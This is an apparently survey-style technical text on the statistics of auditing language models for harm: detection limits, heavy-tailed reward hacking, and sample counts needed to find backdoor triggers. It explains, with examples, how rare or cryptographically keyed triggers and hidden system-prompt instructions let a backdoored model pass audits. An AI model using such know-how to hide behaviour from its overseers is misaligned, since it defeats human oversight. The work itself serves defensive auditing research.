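An auditor who sees only verdicts cannot measure the divergence and has to detect extra harm by counting harmful responses. Suppose the baseline harm rate is 1%, the audit has 10,000 responses, and the error limits are again 5% and 1%. By the baseline-rate formula, the audit can reliably detect a rise only if it is at least about 0.4 percentage points. Across a million responses in deployment, a rise of that size would add about 4,000 harmful responses to the 10,000 expected from a safe policy.

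Smaller rises in the harm rate usually go undetected. An unsafe policy with a harm rate of 1.1% would pass this audit about three quarters of the time, and it would cause 1,000 extra harms per million responses.

Auditing a million responses instead of 10,000 lowers the smallest reliably detectable rise only tenfold, to about 0.04 points, or 400 extra harms per million responses. An auditor who always checks 1% of the traffic will therefore detect smaller rises as the service grows, but the total harm that can escape detection still increases, from about 4,000 extra harmful responses for a service that gives a million responses to about 40,000 for one that gives a hundred million.

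Few evaluations report how large a change they could have missed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) proposes that every finding of "no change" should include this figure. Kaplan's own test used 30 questions for each of two traits, with six phrasings of each question, and reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. That is good precision for a small test, but a shift of three percentage points would still amount to 30,000 responses per million.

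Such a figure also applies only to the settings the auditor tested. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice. With reasoning on, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the answers became steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A model could pass a careful audit with reasoning on, then give harmful answers after an operator turned reasoning off to save money.

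### Severity and heavy tails

A harm rate does not distinguish harms by kind or severity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) replaces the single rate with a profile of eight kinds of misbehaviour, measured on 3,202 test items. It finds that fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall rate can have very different profiles.

If the judge scores severity from 0 to 1, the event bound still holds, with the average score in place of the harm rate. The bound fails if severity has no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved the underlying result for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a reward model to predict people's ratings and then trains the language model to earn high rewards, usually with a penalty on D(Q||P). The penalty is meant to keep the language model away from responses that the reward model badly overrates.

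Their theorem concerns heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the reward under P is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any positive ε, some policy Q has an average reward above M and a divergence D(Q||P) below ε.

The proof uses the same kind of policy that reaches the event bound. For a high threshold t, the policy raises the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, without changing their relative frequencies. These rewards all exceed t, so they contribute at least c to the average. The divergence is at most about (c/t) ln(1/T), where T is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/T) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases, while the gain in average reward remains.

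Suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ for t of at least 1, which gives an average reward of 1.5. The probability of a reward above ten million is then 10^−21. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 adds 150 to the average but produces a divergence of only 0.00036 nats. The arithmetic is the same for damage instead of reward. An audit of 10,000 responses would probably include none of these extreme cases.

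This cannot happen when the reward has light tails. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the gain in average reward is at most on the order of √D(Q||P) if the reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. For a normal reward, a divergence of 0.001 nats can raise the average by at most 0.045 standard deviations. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an exact formula for the gain from the best policy under a KL penalty, which is the penalty's weight times the sum of D(Q||P) and D(P||Q).

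Kwa and colleagues prove that bad policies exist close to the safe one, but not that training will find them. They also assume that the reward depends only on the finished text. The reward can grow very large while the responses stay no more useful than the base model's only if the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model and usefulness itself is light-tailed. Capping the reward prevents this failure, but it can distort the goal where extreme outcomes matter, as in financial trading.

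Tests found little sign of the problem in existing reward models. On 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat, rewards from the open model Starling 7B-alpha were roughly normally distributed. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards found one scoring 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the language model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using it in 1% of responses would require 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so more extreme rewards could exist.

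Light-tailed reward errors do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty increases usefulness without limit. But they doubt that the errors are independent in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and gives an example in which the largest errors occur where the true goal is least met, so optimizing the measured reward makes the true result worse.

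The most direct reply replaces the KL penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence of order r, for r above 1:

ln[Σ Q(x)^r P(x)^(1−r)] / (r − 1).

Because of the power r, a very large likelihood ratio greatly increases the Rényi divergence even when it affects few responses. In the example above, the divergence of order 2 is about 25 nats, compared with 0.00036 for KL. Zhang and colleagues proved that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the average reward for a large class of heavy-tailed rewards. Their class excludes power laws like the one in the example, but limiting the divergence of order 2 limits the average for any reward with a finite variance. A limit of 0.001 nats would keep the average in the example from rising by more than 0.03.

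Zhang and colleagues also trained a small language model on artificially heavy-tailed rewards, made by raising ordinary rewards to powers as high as the tenth. With a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, that score levelled off instead. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) had already found that the closely related chi-squared divergence often prevented reward hacking better than KL in five test environments. Rényi penalties therefore look like a sensible precaution, but Zhang and colleagues had to create the heavy tails because common open reward models appear to have light ones.

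### KL as a predictor of what fine-tuning changes

The event bound is a worst case, and a typical change of the same size may do no harm. Most evidence on how well KL predicts the effects of fine-tuning concerns forgetting, the loss of abilities that the training did not target. This evidence is only an indirect guide to safety.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide the strongest support in *RL's Razor*. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. On the digit task, D(P||Q) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, where P is the original model and Q is the fine-tuned one. D(Q||P) explained 93% and total variation distance 80%. For language models, D(P||Q) explained 71%.

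Later results are weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 across models, training methods and datasets, so KL explained only about 27% of the variation. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), higher KL went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each of those correlations is based on only six data points, so the negative ones may be due to chance.

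In *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer a plausible explanation for the mixed results. Close to the original model, the KL divergence measures the size of an update, while the update's direction determines which behaviour changes. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 300,000 science questions with answers but no reasoning steps. Training the whole model made it drift steadily from the original and worsened its reasoning. Training only selected layers on the same kind of data improved the model on the target task and preserved its reasoning.

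## When the policies differ only on rare inputs

When an unsafe policy differs from the safe one only on triggers, the number of samples an auditor needs depends mainly on how often triggers appear, no matter how harmful the responses to them would be.

### The chance of missing every trigger

If the trigger rate is ε, one random input contains no trigger with probability 1 − ε, and n independent inputs all miss with probability (1 − ε)^n. Suppose that the safe policy never misbehaves, the unsafe one always misbehaves on a trigger, and the judge makes no mistakes. An auditor who raises the alarm at the first harmful response then has no false alarms and a miss rate of

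β = (1 − ε)^n, so n = ln β / ln(1 − ε), rounded up.

At a trigger rate of 0.1%, the auditor needs 2,995 inputs to detect the unsafe policy 95% of the time. The first trigger appears after 1,000 inputs on average.

| Trigger rate | Inputs for 95% detection | Inputs for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

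Srivastava writes that detection "requires" at least ln(1/β)/ε inputs, where ε is the trigger rate and β is the chance of missing the trigger. At a trigger rate of 0.1%, that is 2,996 inputs for a 5% chance of a miss and 4,606 for a 1% chance. The proof shows only that this many inputs are enough, because it replaces (1 − ε)^n, the chance that n inputs all miss the trigger, with the slightly larger e^(−nε). For rare triggers, the number actually required is only slightly smaller.

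Even ordinary words differ widely in how often they would trigger a backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that make a model insert an attacker's code when the prompt contains a certain word. The words included "please", "function" and "given", which appear in 0.1%, 15% and 23% of the coding instructions used for training. An attacker might choose a common word to evade a detector that looks for out-of-place text. But if the backdoor always works, an auditor needs only 12 random instructions for a 95% chance of triggering it when the word is "given", and 2,995 when it is "please".

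### Why Stein's estimate is exact here

Stein's lemma gives the same result. If the auditor records only a verdict for each sample, the verdict is "harmless" with probability 1 under P and 1 − ε under Q. D(P||Q) is therefore ln[1/(1 − ε)], so the lemma's exp(−nD) equals (1 − ε)^n for every n.

In the earlier example with 0.001 nats per response, Stein's estimate was much too low because the log-likelihood ratio varied between responses. A safe policy that never misbehaves gets the same verdict on every response, so the ratio doesn't vary and the estimate is right.

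This saving disappears if the safe policy sometimes produces the same behaviour. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds that cover both cases. Let s be the total variation distance between the two policies' responses to an input, averaged over the audit inputs. If the policies always respond differently to triggers and identically to everything else, s is the trigger rate. For any test on n samples, the probability of flagging the unsafe policy exceeds the probability of flagging the safe one by at most ns. A reliable test therefore needs at least on the order of 1/s samples.

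On the order of 1/s² samples are always enough if the auditor knows both policies. For each input, the auditor identifies the responses that are more probable under the unsafe policy, then counts how often the audited policy gives one of them. Halving the difference quadruples the number of samples, as it does when detecting a rise in a baseline harm rate. The number of samples an audit needs is close to the lower figure when the baseline is zero and close to the higher one when the baseline is substantial.

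### Triggers that work only some of the time

A trigger may not always cause harmful behaviour. If the unsafe policy misbehaves on a trigger with probability c, each response reveals it with probability cε, so cε replaces ε in the formula for n. With a trigger rate of 0.1% and c = 10%, a 95% chance of detection takes 29,956 responses instead of 2,995.

The auditor could also send each prompt ten times. Ten responses to one trigger would include a harmful one 65% of the time, so the audit would need only 4,598 different prompts. But it would need about 46,000 responses in total, because some of them would go to triggers that had already produced a harmful response. Repeating prompts is therefore worthwhile only when good prompts are scarce.

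Su and colleagues tested a trigger of this kind by adding a hidden instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The hidden instruction was to misbehave whenever a certain token appeared in the user's message. On a test suite without that token, the altered Qwen2.5-7B made the same decisions as the clean version on every task, and both had a harm rate of 13.3%. On 58 prompts with the token, the altered version's harm rate was 81%. The same instruction produced harm rates of 48% in Llama-3.1-8B and 100% in Qwen2.5-14B.

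The trigger rate on the original suite was zero, so running more of the same tasks would never have exposed the instruction. Even if 0.1% of the prompts had contained the token, the harm rate would have risen only from 13.3% to about 13.4%. The baseline-rate formula implies that an auditor who counted harmful verdicts would need about four million responses to detect that rise with error limits of 5% and 1%. An auditor with a clean copy could instead compare the two versions' answers prompt by prompt. If the versions agree on every prompt without the token, a single disagreement proves that something has changed, and several thousand prompts would be enough.

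### Estimating the risk in deployment

Triggers may be much more common in deployment than in the audit. Let τ be the trigger rate in deployment and L the increase in the harm rate on triggers. The unsafe policy's harm rate in deployment then exceeds the safe policy's by τL. Srivastava asks how accurately a passive auditor, who can only draw inputs from the audit distribution, can estimate the deployment harm rate.

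The proof uses Le Cam's two-point method, which shows that a quantity is hard to estimate by finding two possibilities that give it very different values but produce nearly the same data. Here the two possibilities are the safe policy and the unsafe one.

An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two harm rates is off by at least τL/2. The side it falls on is in effect a guess about which policy the auditor is testing. When both policies are equally likely, any such guess is wrong with probability at least ½(1 − dₙ), where dₙ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the n observations under the two policies. *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) derives this inequality as a special case of a more general bound.

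To limit dₙ, imagine auditing both policies with the same inputs and the same random choices. The two records are identical unless an input contains a trigger, so 1 − dₙ is at least (1 − ε)^n. Multiplying the error by its probability gives Srivastava's bound. For at least one of the two policies,

average error ≥ (τL/4)(1 − ε)^n.

Suppose that triggers make up 0.01% of audit inputs and 10% of deployment inputs, that they always cause harm, and that the policies are otherwise harmless. After 1,000 audit inputs, the bound on the average error is 2.3 percentage points.

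A small change to the proof doubles the bound. The distances from any estimate to the two possible harm rates add up to at least τL. Using this instead of the midpoint gives (τL/2)(1 − ε)^n, or 4.5 points in the example. An auditor who ignored the data and always answered 5% would be off by 5 points, so the 1,000 responses can reduce the error by at most about half a point.

*Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014) uses a version of Le Cam's method for squared error in which the factor exp(−nD(P||Q)) shrinks with n. For verdicts with a baseline of zero, this factor is again (1 − ε)^n, as in Stein's lemma. Srivastava also extends the passive bound to triggers that work only partly. If the total variation distance between the two policies' responses to a trigger is at most c, then cε replaces ε, as in the formula for n.

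### Auditors who choose their inputs

An adaptive auditor chooses each input after seeing the earlier responses and is not tied to any audit distribution. This helps when the responses contain clues about where the triggers are. Srivastava constructs a family of policies whose responses contain no such clues.

A hash function assigns each input a number between 0 and 1 that looks random, and an input is a trigger if its number is below ε. The function comes from a family in which the numbers of any n different inputs are independent, such as polynomials with n random coefficients over a large enough finite field. The auditor knows the family but not the coefficients. So after the auditor learns that fewer than n inputs are not triggers, the next input is still a trigger with probability ε.

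Srivastava applies Yao's principle to cover auditors who make random choices. To prove that every randomised strategy does badly against some policy, one need only draw the policy at random and show that every fixed strategy does badly on average. A randomised strategy is a random choice among fixed ones, so on average it does no better than the best fixed strategy, and against at least one policy it does no better than its own average.

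Srivastava shows that the chance that n queries find a trigger is at most nε. For n different inputs, the chance is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^n. Until a query hits a trigger, every response is what a safe policy would have given, so the auditor cannot use the responses to find one. An adaptive auditor therefore needs the same 2,995 inputs against these policies as one who picks inputs at random.

The resulting bound on the error in estimating deployment harm, (εL/4)(1 − nε), is much weaker than the passive one. With a trigger rate of 0.1%, triggers that always cause harm and 100 queries, it guarantees an average error of at least about 0.02 percentage points. The hash function treats all inputs alike, so the average trigger rate in deployment is also ε. An auditor who reports no added risk therefore cannot be far wrong on average. An error that small still matters if a single harmful response could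 be catastrophic.

Srivastava points out that if a trigger is common in deployment but rare in every test the auditor could devise, it depends on information the auditor lacks. It could be the name of a confidential project that employees often mention. In the extreme case, the trigger depends on a cryptographic key, and every deployment input could contain it without any feasible test finding it. For ordinary secrets, the best remedy is to test the policy on a sample of real deployment inputs. If 10% of deployment inputs contain the trigger, a sample of 29 gives a 95% chance of detection.

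### Searching a list of possible triggers

Sometimes the auditor can list M candidate triggers, such as all the words in a dictionary, and assume that at most one of them works. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) studies this kind of search for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

In the "hidden-branch" construction, an agent starts at a root and enters one of M corridors at random. Every step earns the same reward, so all policies get a perfect score. Policy i takes an unusual action everywhere in corridor i and the normal action in all the others. The auditor must identify which of the M policies the agent is using, and can ask what the policy would do at any point in any corridor and get an exact answer.

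If all M policies are equally likely, the auditor's probability of success after n queries is at most (n + 1)/M. The queries include the right corridor with probability at most n/M. If they miss it, with probability (M − n)/M, the auditor has to guess among the remaining M − n corridors, which adds (M − n)/M × 1/(M − n) = 1/M. For 90% success, the auditor needs 14 queries with 16 corridors and 921 with 1,024. By Yao's principle, no randomised strategy can guarantee this success rate with fewer queries.

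An auditor who only wants to know whether a trigger exists does little better. With a million candidates, a 95% chance of detection takes 950,000 queries if each one tests a different candidate, or about three million if candidates are drawn at random with repeats, as in the first table. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 100 million ordered pairs, so a two-word trigger could take 95 million queries to detect with the same probability.

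### When each response is noisy

The corridor auditor learns the policy's exact behaviour from a single query, but an auditor who sees only sampled responses may have to test each candidate many times. Suppose the policies respond differently to only one of the M candidates, the trigger, and let D be D(P||Q) for one response to it. Shihab and colleagues prove that even an adaptive auditor needs at least on the order of M/D samples.

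The proof starts from an audit of the safe policy with n samples. Let Nᵢ be the average number that go to candidate i.

1. If candidate i is the trigger, only the responses to it carry evidence. The divergence between the safe and unsafe records is therefore NᵢD.
2. The Nᵢ add up to n, so the average of these divergences over all M candidates is nD/M.
3. The auditor does not know which candidate is the trigger, so the unsafe record is a mixture of M possibilities. KL divergence is convex, which means that the divergence from the safe record to the mixture is at most the average, nD/M.
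4. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the safe record and the mixture is at most √(nD/(2M)).
5. The sum of the two error rates is at least 1 minus this distance. Solving for n gives

n ≥ 2(1 − alpha − beta)² M/D.

For a million candidates and 0.5 nats per response, M/D is two million. If the two error rates may add up to as much as one third, as in the theorem of Shihab and colleagues, the auditor needs at least about 1.8 million samples. If the error rates are limited to 5% and 1%, the auditor needs at least about 3.5 million.

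These minimums are lower than they need to be because they rely on Pinsker's inequality. As with two known policies, the data processing inequality requires a divergence of at least 4.18 nats for error rates of 5% and 1%. nD/M must therefore be at least 4.18, which raises the minimum to about 8.4 million samples. Some audits need close to that many. For example, if the safe policy never misbehaves and the trigger works 39% of the time, D is 0.5 nats. Ten responses to each candidate, or ten million in all, would then give a miss rate of 0.7% and no false alarms.

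D falls steeply as the effect of the trigger gets smaller. Shihab and colleagues trained a simulated robot to cross a maze and calculated D for changes to its movements at a trigger point. A change as large as the normal random variation in its movements gave 0.5 nats per sample, and a change one fifth as large gave 0.02. The smaller change therefore takes 25 times as many samples to detect.

When D is large, M/D can be too low an estimate of the samples needed. In a simple version of the video game Breakout, a trigger that swapped the agent's preferred action for another gave a D of 3.61 nats. With 10,000 candidate screens, M/D is 2,773 samples. But that many samples could cover at most 2,773 screens, so at least 72% of possible triggers would go untested.

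Malloy, Tang and Nowak (2012), in *The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations*, prove a bound that allows for this. They study the search for one atypical population among many when a small fraction π of them is atypical. If the search is to be almost always right, the average number of samples must be at least about

(1/π) × the larger of 1 and 1/D.

The 1 is there because the searcher has to look at about 1/π populations to come across an atypical one, however obvious it is.

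Testing every candidate the same number of times is wasteful when ordinary candidates sometimes look suspicious by chance. Among a million candidates, a few safe ones will produce long runs of suspicious responses, and a fixed number of tests has to be large enough to rule all of these out. This multiplies the total number of tests by a factor on the order of ln(1/π), or about 14 when π is one in a million. Malloy and colleagues show that an adaptive search avoids this factor by dropping most candidates early and taking more samples only from those that still look suspicious. The SETI project, which looks for radio signals from other civilisations, similarly measures a star at a given frequency up to five times and moves on at the first weak reading.

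### What makes a search cheap

An audit can be easy even when there are many possible policies. Shihab and colleagues describe a robot that must cross an 8 × 8 grid from one corner to the opposite one by a shortest route. There are 3,432 such routes, but an auditor can learn which one the robot takes in 14 queries by asking which way it would go from the first square, then from the next, and so on. With the same number of hidden corridors, the auditor would need 3,088 queries for a 90% chance of success.

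The difference is in how many possibilities each answer rules out. Half of the routes start to the right and half start downwards, so the first answer eliminates 1,716 of them, whereas a query in the wrong corridor eliminates only one policy.

An auditor searching for a backdoor's trigger has to get clues from the model's responses to wrong guesses. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) shows how much these responses can matter. It considers image classifiers with a backdoor that makes them report a target label when the image contains a small patch. The auditor knows the list of possible models, each with its own working patch, and has to find the patch that works on the model being tested. A wrong patch produces one of several other labels.

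Hwang and Seok constructed two families of such models. In both families, each patch works on the same models, and each label is equally common in response to any given patch. The label produced by a wrong patch can halve the number of remaining possibilities in the first family, but may rule out only one in the second. The table gives the number of queries needed to be certain of finding a working patch.

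| Possible models | First family | Second family | Either family, if the auditor learns only whether the patch worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 1,572,864 | 20 | 524,287 | 1,572,863 |

For the three smaller sizes, they trained real classifiers to behave this way, and all 6,048 responses they checked matched the design. The last column follows the same law as the hidden corridors. A search can therefore need enormously more samples if the judge reports only whether the backdoor fired, while the best one-bit summary adds relatively few when the auditor knows both policies. Auditors should keep the full responses, including those that look harmless.

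A search also takes fewer guesses when many inputs set off the same backdoor. Hwang and Seok count any working trigger as a success, since patterns other than the planted one can work. If 1,000 of a million candidates work, each random guess has a 0.1% chance of success, and 2,995 guesses give a 95% chance of finding a working trigger. Attackers can try to prevent this. Hwang and Seok mention an attack, BELT, that makes near copies of the trigger less likely to work while keeping the original effective.

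## Testing one response at a time and stopping early

The sample sizes so far assume that the auditor fixes the number of responses before starting. An auditor who weighs the evidence after every response can stop once it is strong enough, which often cuts the average number of responses needed by half or more. But this requires a test designed for repeated checks, because repeatedly checking the results of an ordinary test causes far more false alarms than the auditor intended.

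### Wald's test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s, originally for quality control in factories. It distinguishes a known P from a known Q as follows:

1. The auditor starts a running total, F, at zero.
2. After each response x, the auditor adds its log-likelihood ratio, ln[P(x)/Q(x)].
3. If F rises to ln[(1 − alpha)/beta], the auditor passes the policy.
4. If F falls to −ln[(1 − beta)/alpha], the auditor raises the alarm.
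5. Otherwise the auditor draws another response.

For error limits of 5% and 1%, the thresholds are 4.55 and −2.99. If the harm rates are 1% and 2%, the auditor passes a policy whose first 449 responses are all harmless and raises the alarm if the first five are all harmful. Most audits produce a mix of harmless and harmful responses, so F moves up and down for a while before it reaches a threshold.

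The thresholds limit both error rates. Every run that ends in a pass is at least (1 − alpha)/beta times as probable under P as under Q. These runs have a total probability of at most 1 under P, so their total probability under Q is at most beta/(1 − alpha), which is 1.05% here. The same argument limits the false alarm rate to alpha/(1 − beta), or 5.05%. The true rates are usually lower because the last response tends to move F slightly past the threshold.

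To find the average length, Wald used the fact that the average final value of F equals the average number of responses times the average contribution of one response. For a safe policy, F ends near 4.55 in 95% of audits and near −2.99 in the other 5%, so its average is 4.18. Each response contributes D(P||Q) on average. In general,

average if safe ≈ [(1 − alpha) ln((1 − alpha)/beta) − alpha ln((1 − beta)/alpha)] / D(P||Q)

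average if unsafe ≈ [(1 − beta) ln((1 − beta)/alpha) − beta ln((1 − alpha)/beta)] / D(Q||P).

If both divergences are 0.001 nats, the test needs an average of about 4,200 responses for a safe policy and 2,900 for an unsafe one, compared with 7,900 for a test of fixed length. The unsafe policy needs fewer because, under these limits, an alarm requires less evidence than a pass. The table also shows how often an audit would run longer than the fixed test, estimated with the normal approximation.

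| True policy | Average length | Audits longer than 7,900 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (P) | 4,200 | 9% |
| Unsafe (Q) | 2,900 | 4% |
| Halfway between | 6,800 | 31% |

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2026) credits Wald and Wolfowitz with proving in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer samples on average than Wald's. This holds under both P and Q, so the auditor doesn't have to accept slower passes to get faster alarms. The data processing inequality makes this plausible. For a test that stops early, the inequality holds with the average number of samples in place of n, and it gives minimum averages of 4,177 and 2,910 for these error limits. Wald's test exceeds these minimums only because of its overshoot.

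The proof assumes that responses are independent and that both distributions are known exactly, and it covers only P and Q. Under a policy halfway between them, F tends neither to rise nor to fall, so the audit takes longer. With each error rate limited to 0.1%, auditing such a policy would take about 23,900 responses on average, more than the 19,100 the fixed test needs.

The advantage of stopping early grows as the error limits tighten. Naghshvar and Javidi (2012) proved in *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* that, once the limits are tight enough, a fixed-length test needs at least twice as many samples as a test that stops early uses on average. The ratio approaches four when the policies are close, because the fixed-length test's error exponent is then about D/4 (the Chernoff information), while Wald's test achieves an exponent of D for both errors.

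### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

An ordinary p-value is the probability that a safe policy would give results at least as suspicious as the ones observed. If the auditor looks once and raises the alarm when the p-value is below 5%, the false alarm rate is 5%. Looking repeatedly and stopping at the first value below 5% raises that rate, because every look is another chance of a false alarm. For a test that reacts to a change in either direction, five equally spaced looks give a false alarm rate of about 14%, ten looks 19% and twenty looks 25%.

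If an auditor tests after every response and sets no limit on the number of responses, the chance of eventually rejecting a safe policy is 100%, as *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out. This happens because the gap between the observed and expected number of harmful responses, measured in standard deviations, keeps fluctuating and eventually exceeds any fixed cutoff.

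The effect is large even in short audits. *Betting against the simulator* (Bortolato, 2026) reports simulations of tests meant to raise a false alarm in 5% of runs. A standard test for a difference between two distributions, recomputed every ten steps for up to 500 steps, raised one in 32% of runs. A set of t-tests, recomputed equally often across 400 steps, raised one in 39%.

### Betting against the safe policy

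Wald's test requires knowing Q, which an auditor rarely does. A betting test also lets the auditor stop at any time, but it requires only a description of what counts as safe. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on each response before seeing it, at odds that would be fair if the policy were safe. If the wealth grows large, that is evidence that the policy is unsafe.

Suppose that a policy is safe if its harm rate is at most 1%. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, give the general update, which in this case is

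new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(x − 0.01)],

where x is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, and λ sets the size of the bet. If λ is 1.01, a harmful response doubles the wealth and a harmless one reduces it by about 1%. At a harm rate of exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 1. At lower rates it is below 1, so the auditor never gains on average against a safe policy.

The auditor raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 1/alpha, or 20 for a false alarm rate of 5%. By Ville's inequality, if the policy is safe, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/alpha is at most alpha, however long the audit runs. For example, suppose an auditor runs many audits of safe policies and stops betting in each one once the wealth reaches 20. No bet is favourable, so the average wealth across the audits can't exceed the starting wealth of 1. The wealth in every audit that reached 20 is still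 at least 20, so at most one audit in 20 can have reached it.

With λ at 1.01, the multipliers are the likelihood ratios of a 2% harm rate to a 1% rate, so this is Wald's test without the threshold for passing. If the policy's harm rate is 2%, the test raises the alarm after about 800 responses on average. The auditor may also change λ after each response, as long as each choice depends only on the responses already seen. The auditor can therefore start with small bets, estimate the harm rate along the way and bet more as the estimate becomes reliable.

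Statisticians call such a record of wealth an e-process. More generally, an e-process is any running score that never goes below zero and whose average when the auditor stops is at most 1 under every safe policy, whatever the stopping rule. Poor bets delay detection but don't increase the false alarm rate.

### The shortest possible test

A power-one test is a test that stops only to raise the alarm and is certain to do so eventually if the policy is unsafe. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas proved two lower bounds on its average length. For an unsafe policy Q, the average number of samples is at least

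ln(1/alpha) / (the smallest D(Q||P) for any safe policy P).

The proof again applies the data processing inequality to the verdict. The test raises an alarm with probability 1 under Q and at most alpha under P, so the responses must provide at least ln(1/alpha) nats of evidence against P on average. This must hold for every safe policy P, including the one most similar to Q.

A more lenient safety standard can therefore make an audit much longer. With a true harm rate of 2% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the bound is 765 responses if the standard permits a harm rate of up to 1%, and about 3,900 if it permits up to 1.5%.

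Their other bound covers an auditor who doesn't know how far the policy is from the nearest safe one and wants to detect any gap, however small. Let K be the smallest divergence in the first bound. As K goes to zero with alpha fixed, the average number of samples must be at least on the order of

(1/K) ln ln(1/K)

for most policies in any sequence that approaches a single safe policy.

The extra factor comes from limiting false alarms for every size of gap. A test that detects large gaps early and small gaps late has a separate period for detecting each size. A safe policy could cause a false alarm in any of these periods, and the probabilities of these false alarms must add up to no more than alpha. The probabilities therefore have to shrink from one period to the next, so the test must require more evidence for smaller gaps.

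Agrawal and colleagues also construct a case without the extra factor, in which the first observation reveals the size of the gap. Even where the factor applies, its practical effect is modest. When K falls from 0.001 to one in a million, ln ln(1/K) grows only from 1.9 to 2.6, while 1/K grows a thousandfold.

### Why the absence of an alarm does not certify safety

A betting test with a false alarm rate of 5% never stops in at least 95% of audits of safe policies, so the auditor must eventually end the audit anyway. Low wealth at that point may mean that the policy is safe, that the bets were poor, or that the policy is only slightly unsafe. However long the audit, an unsafe policy can be close enough to the standard to go undetected. If the standard is a harm rate of 1% and the true rate is 1.2%, detection takes at least 15,800 responses on average.

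To pass a policy, the auditor must also choose an unacceptable harm rate and bet against it. For a rate of 2%, a suitable bet multiplies the wealth by 0.99/0.98 after each harmless response and halves it after each harmful one. If the auditor passes the policy only when this wealth reaches 100, a policy with a harm rate of 2% or more has at most a 1% chance of passing. Reaching 100 takes at least 454 harmless responses. The auditor can run this bet alongside the one for the alarm, and the combined procedure is nearly the same as Wald's test.

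Certification is harder when the auditor is searching for weak spots instead of measuring one rate. Zhou and colleagues define a failure as any group of inputs, above a minimum share of the total, on which the system's average score is below a target. They use one e-process to test the claim that no such group exists, and another to test the auditor's claim that its strategy will find such a group within a budget of m observations. Until the budget runs out, the strategy might still succeed, so no valid test can reject the auditor's claim with probability above the test's error limit.

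Rejecting the auditor's claim after that point shows only that this auditor failed to find anything. It is evidence that the whole system is sound if the auditor's strategy would always eventually find a failing group if one existed. Zhou and colleagues tested auditing strategies on a simulated system with a weakness in chemistry questions. Audits with a sampling plan fixed in advance often missed the weakness and passed the system. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could expose it in 15 to 25 observations.

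### Sequential audits of language models

Richter and colleagues were early to apply betting to language models, in work published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. In their test for behavioural shift, a small neural network φ, trained on the scores of earlier responses, places the bets. If b is the baseline model's score on a prompt and b′ the current model's, the wealth changes by a factor of

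[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε),

where ε in this formula is the tolerance, not the trigger rate. The network learns to assign high values to scores that are typical of the baseline and low values to scores typical of the current model. If the two distributions are the same, φ(b) − φ(b′) averages zero and no network can profit. If they differ by no more than the tolerance, the difference averages at most ε. The average factor is then at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1, so Ville's inequality applies.

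The detection rate of almost 80% for the least altered Llama 3 models came from 48 runs per model, with up to 2,000 prompts in each. More heavily altered models took fewer prompts to detect. To measure false alarms, Richter and colleagues compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds and up to 4,000 prompts. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks, such as translation and classification, and found that its toxicity rose each time. One of these models became more toxic than a version that other developers had tuned to refuse less. The test detected all five models in every run when the tolerance was 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only the sampling settings. Detection rates fell as the tolerance approached each model's true distance from the original. For one model, the test raised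 three false alarms in 24 runs at two settings of the tolerance. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, three or more would occur about 12% of the time, so chance could reasonably explain them.

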